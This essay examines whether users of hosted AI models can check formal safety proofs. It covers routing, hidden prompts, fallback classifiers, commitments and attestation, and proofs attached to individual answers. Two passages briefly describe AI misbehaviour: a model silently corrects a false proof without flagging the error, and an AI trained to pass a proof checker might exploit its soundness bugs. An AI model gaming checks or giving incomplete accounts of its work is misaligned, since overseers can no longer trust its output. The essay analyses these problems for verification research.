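# Checking guarantees about AI systems that users can reach only through an API

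## Proofs about programs and models used over the internet

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program has a stated property. Engineers apply it to processor designs, compilers and cryptographic code, where a rare fault can be very expensive. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending it to AI. They gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that equip a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, at best a proof that covers every possible input. They argued that testing alone leaves gaps. OpenAI had ChatGPT examined for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

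Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text through an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another) to the computers of the company that runs the model, called the provider, and receive text back. A proof about the model helps these users only if the program in the proof is the one that answered them. Andrew Dickson centred a 2024 argument against guaranteed safe AI on this condition. How hard the condition is to check depends on what the proof covers and what a request passes through before the user gets an answer.

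### The parts of a proof

Here is a program that a drug pump might use to cap a dose, measured in whole units:

```
cap(x):
    if x > 100:  return 100
    otherwise:   return x
```

The specification is the exact statement to prove, here that cap(x) ≤ 100 for every whole number x. A proof also needs a mathematical description of the program. Here the program is a function with two branches, cap(x) = 100 when x > 100 and cap(x) = x when x ≤ 100, and the proof takes three lines.

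1. If x > 100, then cap(x) = 100, and 100 ≤ 100.
2. If x ≤ 100, then cap(x) = x, so cap(x) ≤ 100.
3. Every whole number falls under line 1 or line 2, so cap(x) ≤ 100 for every x.

A tester could try a million doses and still have infinitely many left. The three lines cover them all.

A proof certificate is a proof written in a formal language, where each line names the rule that justifies it and the earlier lines it relies on. A proof checker is a small program that checks each step and rejects the certificate if any fails. People or search software may take months to find a proof, but nobody has to trust the finder, because the checker is short enough for outsiders to inspect. Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking such proofs. Liang Song (2026), an independent researcher, reports 696 definitions and theorems in Lean in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on proving which configuration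 produced an API response. Song reports that none of them uses the placeholders that Lean accepts for missing steps.

A valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the pump will treat a patient properly. A program that returns 0 for every x also meets the specification, and a pump running it would never deliver any medicine. Or a technician might load a copy of the program with 1000 typed in place of 100. The certificate would still pass the checker, because the proof is correct for the original program, but the pump could deliver ten times the intended maximum.

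The same parts are much larger for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a safety specification, which describes acceptable effects, a verifier, which produces the certificate, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change things outside it. The specification of cap needs no world model because it only relates inputs to outputs, but a specification about whether anyone comes to harm does need one. They concede that "harm" is hard to formalise, and their definition also allows guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Each of these guarantees is about a specific system, and identifying that system in a hosted product takes some work.

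### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat app whether two medicines are safe to take together. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between them document most of the route such a question takes.

Before anything else, the name on the screen has to turn into a particular model. A ChatGPT subscriber picks a name and a level of effort from a menu, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* gives the model behind each choice:

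| What the user has selected | What answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6, at any effort from Instant to Extra High | GPT-6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Pro, past the weekly limit on the $200 plan | GPT-5.6 Thinking, at Medium effort |
| Latest, where the newer menu has arrived | GPT-6.2 |
| Think, on the Free and Go plans | GPT-5.6 Luna |

So the name "GPT-6" covers two models, and a third replaces one of them when an allowance runs out. OpenAI switched existing "Latest" selections to GPT-6 when it came out, and in the newer menu "Latest" means GPT-6.2. A router is the software that directs each request to a model. It can follow fixed rules like those in the table or judge each question separately; OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described an earlier default as "a single auto-switching system".

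The app puts a system prompt, a block of instructions that the chat window does not display, in front of the question it sends to the chosen model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API. The prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 has published prompts from October 2025 and January 2026.

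These instructions have visible effects. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the published prompts of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and found a new section that forbids drawing known characters. He asked for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, an example from the prompt, and got the scripted refusal almost word for word. When he asked about rules for ending a conversation, which are not in the published text, Fable 5.1 replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it leaves some versions unpublished.

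The model then processes the prompt and question using its weights, the billions of learned numbers that, with its architecture, determine what it computes. The provider chooses how many bits to use for each number. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes of memory; at 8 bits, they take up 70. The smaller version, called quantized, often runs faster but computes a slightly different function. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the 8-bit formats INT8 and FP8 among the substitutes that a provider could serve under the full-precision model's name to save money. It also describes a more innocent possibility, that a provider with too many requests for one variant might send some of them to a less busy one.

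The weights produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A sampling rule picks one token, and the model runs again with that token added to the text, building the answer one token at a time. When a setting called temperature is 0, the rule always picks the most probable token; otherwise it draws at random according to the probabilities. Providers also let customers set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, under a single model ID. A safety test at low effort and a customer's request at max effort therefore use the same named model under different settings.

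Anthropic runs separate classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It describes them as smaller AI systems that detect requests in restricted areas. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that these checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. If the question about medicines strayed into toxicology, a classifier might well flag it, and another model would then answer in Fable's place. The fallback model is Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

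API customers have to switch fallback on. The response then includes a field naming the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, and that the field again shows the change. The notice, the label and the field are all the provider's reports about itself, and providers have not always given such reports. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for safeguards that had altered some Fable 5 answers without notice.

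Everything that shapes a response, from the router to the underlying serving software, makes up the served configuration. Providers' promises of stability cover less than this. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID and to give any updated version a new ID. But it says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under an existing ID, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Such an update would not affect a proof about the weights alone, but it could invalidate a proof about the text that reaches the user by changing a part that the proof relied on. A configuration takes many details to specify. Song's formal description has fourteen entries, one of which is the weights, and still leaves out external classifiers.

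### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer releases the weights, is in a much better position. The user keeps the weights on their own disk, picks the software that runs them, writes the system prompt and sets the temperature. No filter or fallback model runs unless the user installs one.

That user can also check that the file is the right one. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Under the standard function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" is a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. If a proof concerns weights with a certain hash, the user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded file to check whether these are the weights in the proof.

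A digital signature shows who issued a file or statement. For instance, a phone maker signs each software update with a private key that it keeps secret. Every phone holds the corresponding public key and rejects any update whose signature does not match, including one that an attacker altered in transit.

A commitment lets a party fix some data now without revealing it. Suppose Alice calls a coin toss by telephone. She writes "heads", adds a long random string, and sends Bob the hash of the whole. The random string prevents Bob from working out her call by hashing "heads" and "tails" himself and seeing which one matches. After the toss, Alice reveals the word and the string, and Bob recomputes the hash, so she cannot claim that she called "tails". A provider can commit to secret weights in the same way, and Song's scheme also includes the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling key in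 the commitment.

None of this lets a remote user verify which weights produced a response. A provider could publish the hash of weights file A, which a safety proof describes, and then load file B onto its servers. The published hash would still be correct for A. To detect the switch, the user would have to hash the file on the server, but the user receives only the model's output. Even if A is an open model and the user has a copy, hashing that copy doesn't show which file the server is running.

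It doesn't help much either if the provider signs every answer together with the hash of A. The signature would prove that the provider claimed A produced the answer, which could matter in court if someone later showed the claim to be false. But such a receipt, as Song puts it, "is a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The user still lacks a link between the published hash and the computation that produced the answer. Possible links include attestation, in which a key held in the machine's hardware signs a report of the software loaded there, and cryptographic proofs about the computation.

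### Why the same weights can give different answers

An honest service that hosts an open model can fail a seemingly simpler check, in which the user sets the temperature to 0, sends the same prompt to the service and to a local copy of the model, and compares the two texts word for word.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In a three-digit example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which is stored as 1250. Because each addition can lose digits, the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

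Thinking Machines found that a language model server produces exactly the same numbers if it processes exactly the same set of requests twice. The variation is therefore mostly not due to parallel parts of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. Instead, a server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its long sums, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which users can't see or control. A different chip or software version can also change the numbers.

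The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates are almost equally probable, and every later token depends on that choice. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With software rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. A provider could therefore remove this source of variation by accepting slower output, but a user who finds a mismatch today cannot conclude from it that the provider swapped the model.

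Rounding also affects the proof. The function cap uses exact whole-number arithmetic, while a model's arithmetic is inexact, so a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers describes a function that no server computes. Song raises a related objection to cryptographic schemes that replace a model's floating-point arithmetic with integers, because the real system and the integer version diverge on long texts and wherever two tokens nearly tie. A proof can apply to the running model only if its description of the program fixes the order of every addition, or if the property holds for every order the server might use.

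## The argument that a remote user cannot check the proof

Dickson was arguing against two proposals. One is the guaranteed safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues. In the other, older proposal, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

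Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a specification, so whoever receives it can check the proof before running it. Early proofs covered modest properties, such as that a program never treats a number as text. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, and they would run it on chips that cannot execute a program without a valid proof. Even a malicious user could not then make an AGI behind an API cause harm that the proof rules out.

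In that scenario the provider has the program and can check the proof, and the danger comes from the user. Dickson asked instead what a proof does for a user who doubts the provider.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed safe AI to help parties who distrust each other, because a certificate can show that a system meets "auditable-to-all-parties" specifications while requiring "minimal trust". They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear work to military use. Dickson took "auditable-to-all-parties" to cover the proofs and guarantees themselves, which is a little broader than the original sentence, where it describes the specifications. The difference matters little for his purpose, because rivals who have all read the specification and checked the certificate still need to know which machine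 the certificate is about, whereas nuclear inspectors visit the plants.

### The argument in six steps

Dickson listed five challenges to these proposals. Four concern whether anyone can produce a strong proof about AI in the physical world. He argued that proofs cover symbols and not things, that the worst threats are too complex to model, that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough, and that AI will be able to help with these problems only when it is too late. The fifth assumes that someone has solved them and given the user a valid proof.

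He began with a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it cannot make dangerous DNA. The owner has the machine on a bench and still can't tell whether its circuits match those in the proof, or whether someone has added a backdoor, a hidden way round the controls. Finding out might mean taking the machine apart down to its smallest components. The user of a chatbot has no machine to take apart. Written out as steps, the argument goes like this:

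1. A proof concerns a system as someone has described it mathematically.
2. A user deals with an actual system, which for a hosted product runs on the provider's computers.
3. The proof helps the user only if the actual system matches the description.
4. The responses that the user receives cannot show that it matches.
5. Showing it takes continuous inspection of the hardware, the source code, the design documents and the toolchain (the compilers and other tools that turn source code into a running program).
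6. Leading AI companies are unlikely to allow such inspection, and if they did, the access would create new safety and security risks.

If all six steps hold, a remote user cannot verify a safety guarantee, however good the mathematics is. Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, because they describe what went wrong with the drug pump when its technician loaded a program with 1000 in place of 100. Steps 4 to 6 could be false, because they depend on what evidence exists and who will provide it.

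### A provider with two models

Suppose a provider runs two models and has a valid proof that model A never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual adult maximum. Model B is cheaper to run, but nobody has proved anything about it. The provider publishes the proof for A and sends a user's question to B.

The user downloads the certificate and runs the checker, which accepts it. Everything the provider has published about A is true. But B answers the user's question and recommends 6 grams. So a user can have both a valid proof and a dangerous answer. A more rigorous proof wouldn't help, because the user has no reason to think that A wrote the answer.

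The example also shows that a response can reveal a mismatch. If A provably never recommends more than 4 grams, an answer of 6 grams did not come from A. But no answer can confirm that the provider is running A. B might recommend 4 grams or less in reply to this question and the next thousand, or the provider might use B only at busy times. The user can detect the switch only from an answer above 4 grams, which is what the proof was supposed to prevent, and a user who can recognise that answer as dangerous would have little need of the proof.

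Even with an honest provider, a usage limit or a safety classifier can switch the model. A proof about the usual model would not cover the substitute's answers unless someone had extended it to the substitute.

The provider could try to fix this by proving the same limit for B, or by placing a small program after both models that blocks any recommendation above 4 grams and proving that program correct. The small program would be far easier to verify than a model, at least if the models give doses in a fixed format that it can read. The user would then not need to know which model wrote the answer, but would still need to know that the program was running and that the answer had passed through it. Someone would still have to check that the real system matches its description, though a shorter description makes this easier.

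### Three gaps between a proof and an answer

Arguments about guaranteed safe AI often run together three different ways in which a correct proof can fail to protect someone.

| Gap | What has to match | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World to specification | The formal requirement and the harm that people care about | An answer stays under 4 grams but recommends a dangerous combination of drugs |
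| Described model to running system | The mathematics in the proof and the software and chips in use | An engineer loads the wrong weights, or a memory fault changes them |
| Running system to this response | The system that somebody verified and the source of this particular answer | A router sends the question to another model |

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, describes a similar series in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He says there is a substantial difficulty between each and the next. A remote user, unlike a developer who runs the program on their own machine, also has to connect the program to an answer that arrived over the internet.

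Most of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI is about the gap between the world and the specification. Dickson's example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Nora Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025) accepts that a guarantee holds only relative to a model of the world, but replies that the model can be cautious without being exact. She suggests that we could guarantee a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. The drawback of an inexact model is false alarms, since this method would also reject some useful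 gene therapies.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to quantify the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 0.999 when ε is one in a million and about 0.37 when ε is one in a thousand.

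A similar sum works for the other end of the chain. Let q be the probability that the proven system produced the answer, and s the probability that an answer from any other system is safe. Even with a perfect proof and a perfect world model, the answer is safe with probability

q + (1 − q)s.

If q is 0.9 and s is 0.95, this comes to 0.995. Improving the proof wouldn't raise that figure. The provider would have to make the substitute safer or give the user better evidence that the proven system is the one answering.

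People can easily overlook the gap between the described model and the running system because computers are so reliable. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so many times that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof that assumes memory stores bits perfectly does not cover this attack.

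### How certain a user has to be

Dickson wrote that a user has "no way to know for certain" that a proof matches the system at the other end. This is literally true but not very damaging, because people also bank online without such certainty, and few would dismiss online banking as unverifiable. The browser encrypts the connection and checks that the site controls the bank's web address, but it doesn't check the software that moves the money. For that, customers rely on regulators, auditors and courts, and on their own statements, where a missing payment soon shows up.

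Dickson could answer that the demand for certainty comes from his opponents. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", and that evidence is easy to manufacture in an adversarial setting. By that standard, a user should distrust a provider's statement that it is running model A. The demand for certainty is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a bound on the probability of failure. Ammann objects that critics offer a false choice between total confidence and estimates without guarantees.

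The bank is also an easier case than a chatbot. A customer can see that money has gone and can often get it back. Someone who acts on subtly wrong medical advice, or installs code with a hidden security hole, may never find out where the trouble came from. That's a reason to ask for better evidence than a bank provides, but not for certainty.

Under a more ordinary standard, a proof has some value even to a user who can't complete the chain. Without a proof, the user has to trust the provider's judgement that its model is safe, and even an honest provider may be wrong. A proof narrows what the user has to trust the provider about to whether it serves the weights with a particular hash through a particular program. An auditor could investigate that, an employee could expose a lie about it, and a court could rule on it. Dickson's argument is strongest against the idea that proofs make trust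 in the provider unnecessary. Whether it also shows that users can't have *good* evidence of a match depends on step 5, the claim that only continuous inspection would be enough.

### What the defenders reply

Ammann briefly responds to this challenge by proposing to combine the proof certificate with cryptographic authentication, to show that the proof belongs to a specified system and that nobody has changed it since. She suggests that flexHEG, a proposal for secure devices that would accompany AI chips and enforce agreed rules, could make this possible. She also grants Dickson's point that users would need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

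Ammann's reply depends mainly on the hardware, because a provider's own signature shows only what the provider claims. A device that attested to what it had loaded would give the user evidence from outside the provider's control. If the reply succeeds, nobody would have to watch an entire data centre, but users would have to trust the device, its manufacturer and its protection against tampering. Ammann gives no evidence that such a device exists or would withstand a determined provider, which is perhaps understandable in a reply that covers every major objection to the programme. Her reply leaves Dickson's step 5 in doubt but does not refute it.

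She also has a partial answer to the companies' reluctance. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A company might use one to show that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power while keeping the details secret. If companies can prove things about their systems without exposing the internals, some of the security risks that worried Dickson would go away.

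Tegmark and Omohundro propose a more radical solution, in which governments would require every maker of powerful chips to ensure that its products run only programs with a valid proof of safety. Model B then couldn't run anywhere, and a user wouldn't need to identify the machine that answered, because any machine capable of answering would enforce the same rules. But the rule would need to hold worldwide, and many chips without this restriction are already in use. The chips would also have to detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the chips' sensors would catch every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

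Omohundro argues more broadly that proofs can replace trust between people. In reply to Dickson, he described an engineer who has an argument in their head for why a chip design is correct. The engineer's manager can't follow the argument and has to rely on the engineer's reputation. With a formal proof, the manager and the customer can both run a checker, even if the proof came from an AI that nobody trusts.

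This is right about the people and programs that *find* proofs. But the customer who checks the chip design must still trust that the factory built that design. Omohundro's argument works best when the proof is about something the recipient receives, such as a blueprint, a program or a single answer. It works less well for a hosted model, which stays with the provider.

### Whether chatbots were ever the target

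Ammann doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Dalrymple and colleagues had already pointed out that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, since the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then one would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Ammann sees better prospects in power grids, supply chains and other settings that scientists understand well.

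So Ammann doesn't expect her programme to produce the proof in Dickson's example, that a chatbot won't harm its user. This helps her defence, but it leaves the user with neither the proof nor a way to check it. A power grid operator is in a better position. In the architecture that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a verifier must approve the AI's outputs before they affect anything. An operator that buys control decisions from a remote AI could run the verifier on its own computers, and then it would matter much less which model had produced the decisions.

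Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's reply, found this retreat frustrating. He wrote that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why it matters, though he acknowledged that these were often different people. He also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because less than a year had passed since the main paper and funders were backing projects that would test the idea. Both have a point, but Hatfield-Dodds's first complaint doesn't depend on timing. The general-purpose assistants that people reach through an API don't operate in closed domains, and success with power grids would not by itself produce a proof about them.

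### Whether anyone has proved a large model safe

Nobody has published a useful safety proof for a frontier language model. Some properties are easy to prove but hold for dangerous models as well as safe ones. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a model's token probabilities lying between 0 and 1. For anything more ambitious, he says that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

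The defenders mostly agree with him. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI seeks guarantees about a formal world model, which might contain small neural networks, rather than about large AI models. Omohundro, in a comment on the same post, says researchers can prove bounds on simpler networks but thinks their methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

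A small example shows why size is such an obstacle. The simplest of these methods passes ranges through a network instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0 and 1, a unit that doubles it must produce something between 0 and 2. Repeating this through the last layer gives a range for the output. If every value in that range is acceptable, the guarantee is proved for every input between 0 and 1. But the ranges don't record how values are related. Suppose two units both hold the input x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. The method uses only the two units' ranges, both 0 to 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result.

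These errors build up. If each of 40 layers made the range twice as wide as it should be, the final range would be about a trillion times too wide, which is too wide to rule anything out. More refined methods replace the ranges with geometric shapes, called zonotopes and polyhedra, that preserve some of the relationships between values. They give tighter bounds but need more computation. Even a perfect bound on a model's outputs would have to be checked against a specification of harmful text, and nobody has written one.

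Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by not deploying neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. They argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn, so once the learning is done, ordinary code could do the same job equally well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and expects people to keep using networks for those tasks.

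The tools for this are improving quickly. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI systems asked to write formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Success at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's team is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. These figures show that AI can increasingly write programs to a given specification and prove them correct, but not that such a program could do the work of a language model. The requirements for a messaging app are also much easier to state than what makes a conversation harmless.

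For now, the safety claims that reach users of a hosted model rest on test results, published evaluations and auditors' reports. Dickson's steps 1 to 4 apply to these as well as to proofs. An evaluation of model A in one configuration is evidence about that configuration, and a user whose question went to model B can't rely on it.

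## Proofs about an answer instead of the system

A hosted model can return an answer together with a proof that the answer is correct, and the user can check the proof on their own computer without knowing which model wrote the answer. Similarly, anyone can check a stranger's claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers. A user who can check an answer this way doesn't need a binding, which is evidence that the system a proof describes is the one that produced the response.

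### A sorting function with a certificate

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model for a function that sorts lists of whole numbers, with a proof in Lean that it works. She writes the specification herself. For every list L:

1. the numbers in sort(L) never decrease from one position to the next;
2. every number occurs in sort(L) exactly as often as it occurs in L.

The model returns a certificate and this program, in simplified notation:

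```
insert(x, L):
    if L is empty:      return [x]
    if x ≤ first(L):    return x followed by L
    otherwise:          return first(L) followed by insert(x, rest(L))

sort(L):
    if L is empty:      return L
    otherwise:          return insert(first(L), sort(rest(L)))
```

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. The proof then assumes that sort works for every list of n numbers and shows that it works for n + 1. Sort first sorts the last n numbers, which works by assumption. Insert then puts the remaining number in front of the first one that is at least as large. Everything before that point is smaller, so the list stays in order, and insert adds the number without dropping any others. Sort therefore works for lists of any length.

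The programmer's copy of Lean checks each step of the full version and confirms that the last line proves her specification for this program. She also has to make sure that the proof contains no placeholders and no extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Otherwise a model that couldn't prove the step about insert could assume it instead.

The check gives the same result even if the provider used a cheaper model than it advertised. If an attacker changed ≤ to ≥ in transit, the function would sort [1, 2] into [2, 1], and no valid proof could exist. A poor model might fail to find a proof, which would waste the programmer's time but couldn't make her accept a wrong function.

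### From downloaded code to untrusted data centres

Necula described proof-carrying code in a 1997 conference paper. One early use was for packet filters, small programs that select network traffic and run inside the core of an operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The receiving computer has a fixed safety policy. When a program arrives with its proof, the computer derives a logical formula from the code that is true only if the code obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. A proof about a different program would fail this check. The receiver can confirm for itself that the proof applies to the code because it has both.

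Omohundro wants a potentially unsafe AI system, running in an untrusted data centre, to design software, hardware or control actions and prove that they meet a stated goal. A trusted computer elsewhere would check the proofs and use only designs whose proofs passed.

The obstacle used to be a shortage of proofs, because people had to write most of them by hand, but that is changing fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September 2026 to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, some 13 million lines long. By November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours.

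### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of an unreleased model that outsiders couldn't query. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports finding prompts for only ten of the proofs. Readers knew even less about the system than an API customer usually does. This mattered very little for some of the results, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and a computer can check a Lean proof without access to the model that wrote it.

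Estimates of how many papers have Lean proofs differ. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Quanta Magazine gives about a third. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, he counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted this passage on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

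Readers have to check the manuscripts that lack formal proofs, and some have already turned out to contain errors. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries that some of those Lean hasn't checked may contain serious errors.

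The proofs from OpenAI's model are hard to read. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A reader who can't follow a proof relies on the track record of whoever produced it, but this record is incomplete because OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Those failures don't matter for a result that has a complete certificate.

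A certificate can greatly reduce how much someone has to read to check a result. For example, a new 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check. A number theorist who only wants to know whether the result is true can read the nine lines and run the checker.

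Somebody has to read those lines. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and a month later Buzzard wrote that the tests he recommends for AI-written Lean code had not "been systematically done" for the release. Experts did compare the formal statement with the problem for a separate OpenAI result of 26 October, on the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists checked about a million lines of Lean against the problem and said they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had convened the physicists' committee, but the committee published the code, so others can repeat the comparison.

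A certificate also doesn't vouch for the text that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The false proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the error, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

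They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean code can prove the theorem even if a referee still needs to check the written argument. Similarly, the programmer in the sorting example can rely on the function even if the model's explanation of it is unreliable.

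### What the user still has to get right

The programmer protected herself by writing the specification before she saw the answer. If she had required only that the list be in order and forgotten the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list would have passed. A user who lets the model write both the specification and the proof has to read the specification carefully, since the model may have proved something easier than what the user wanted.

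For well-known problems, a third party can write the specification. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* describes 68 mathematical problems with statements in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Every model has to prove the same statements, although Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors. Few everyday requests have a ready-made specification like this. It would be even harder to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the specification would have to describe that server.

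The checker can also fail. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. An AI system trained to get proofs past the checker might well find such a fault before people do. Users can reduce this risk by running the certificate through a second checker written by different people, because a false proof would then have to exploit a fault in both. Lean also lets a programmer attach a faster implementation to a function without proving that the two behave identically. The programmer should search the code for such replacements, because otherwise she may run a different function from the one she checked.

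Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't worked through the arguments himself. That is a fair description of mathematical understanding, but it matters a great deal to a user who doubts a provider that the authority is a public program on their own computer and not the company whose work they want to check.

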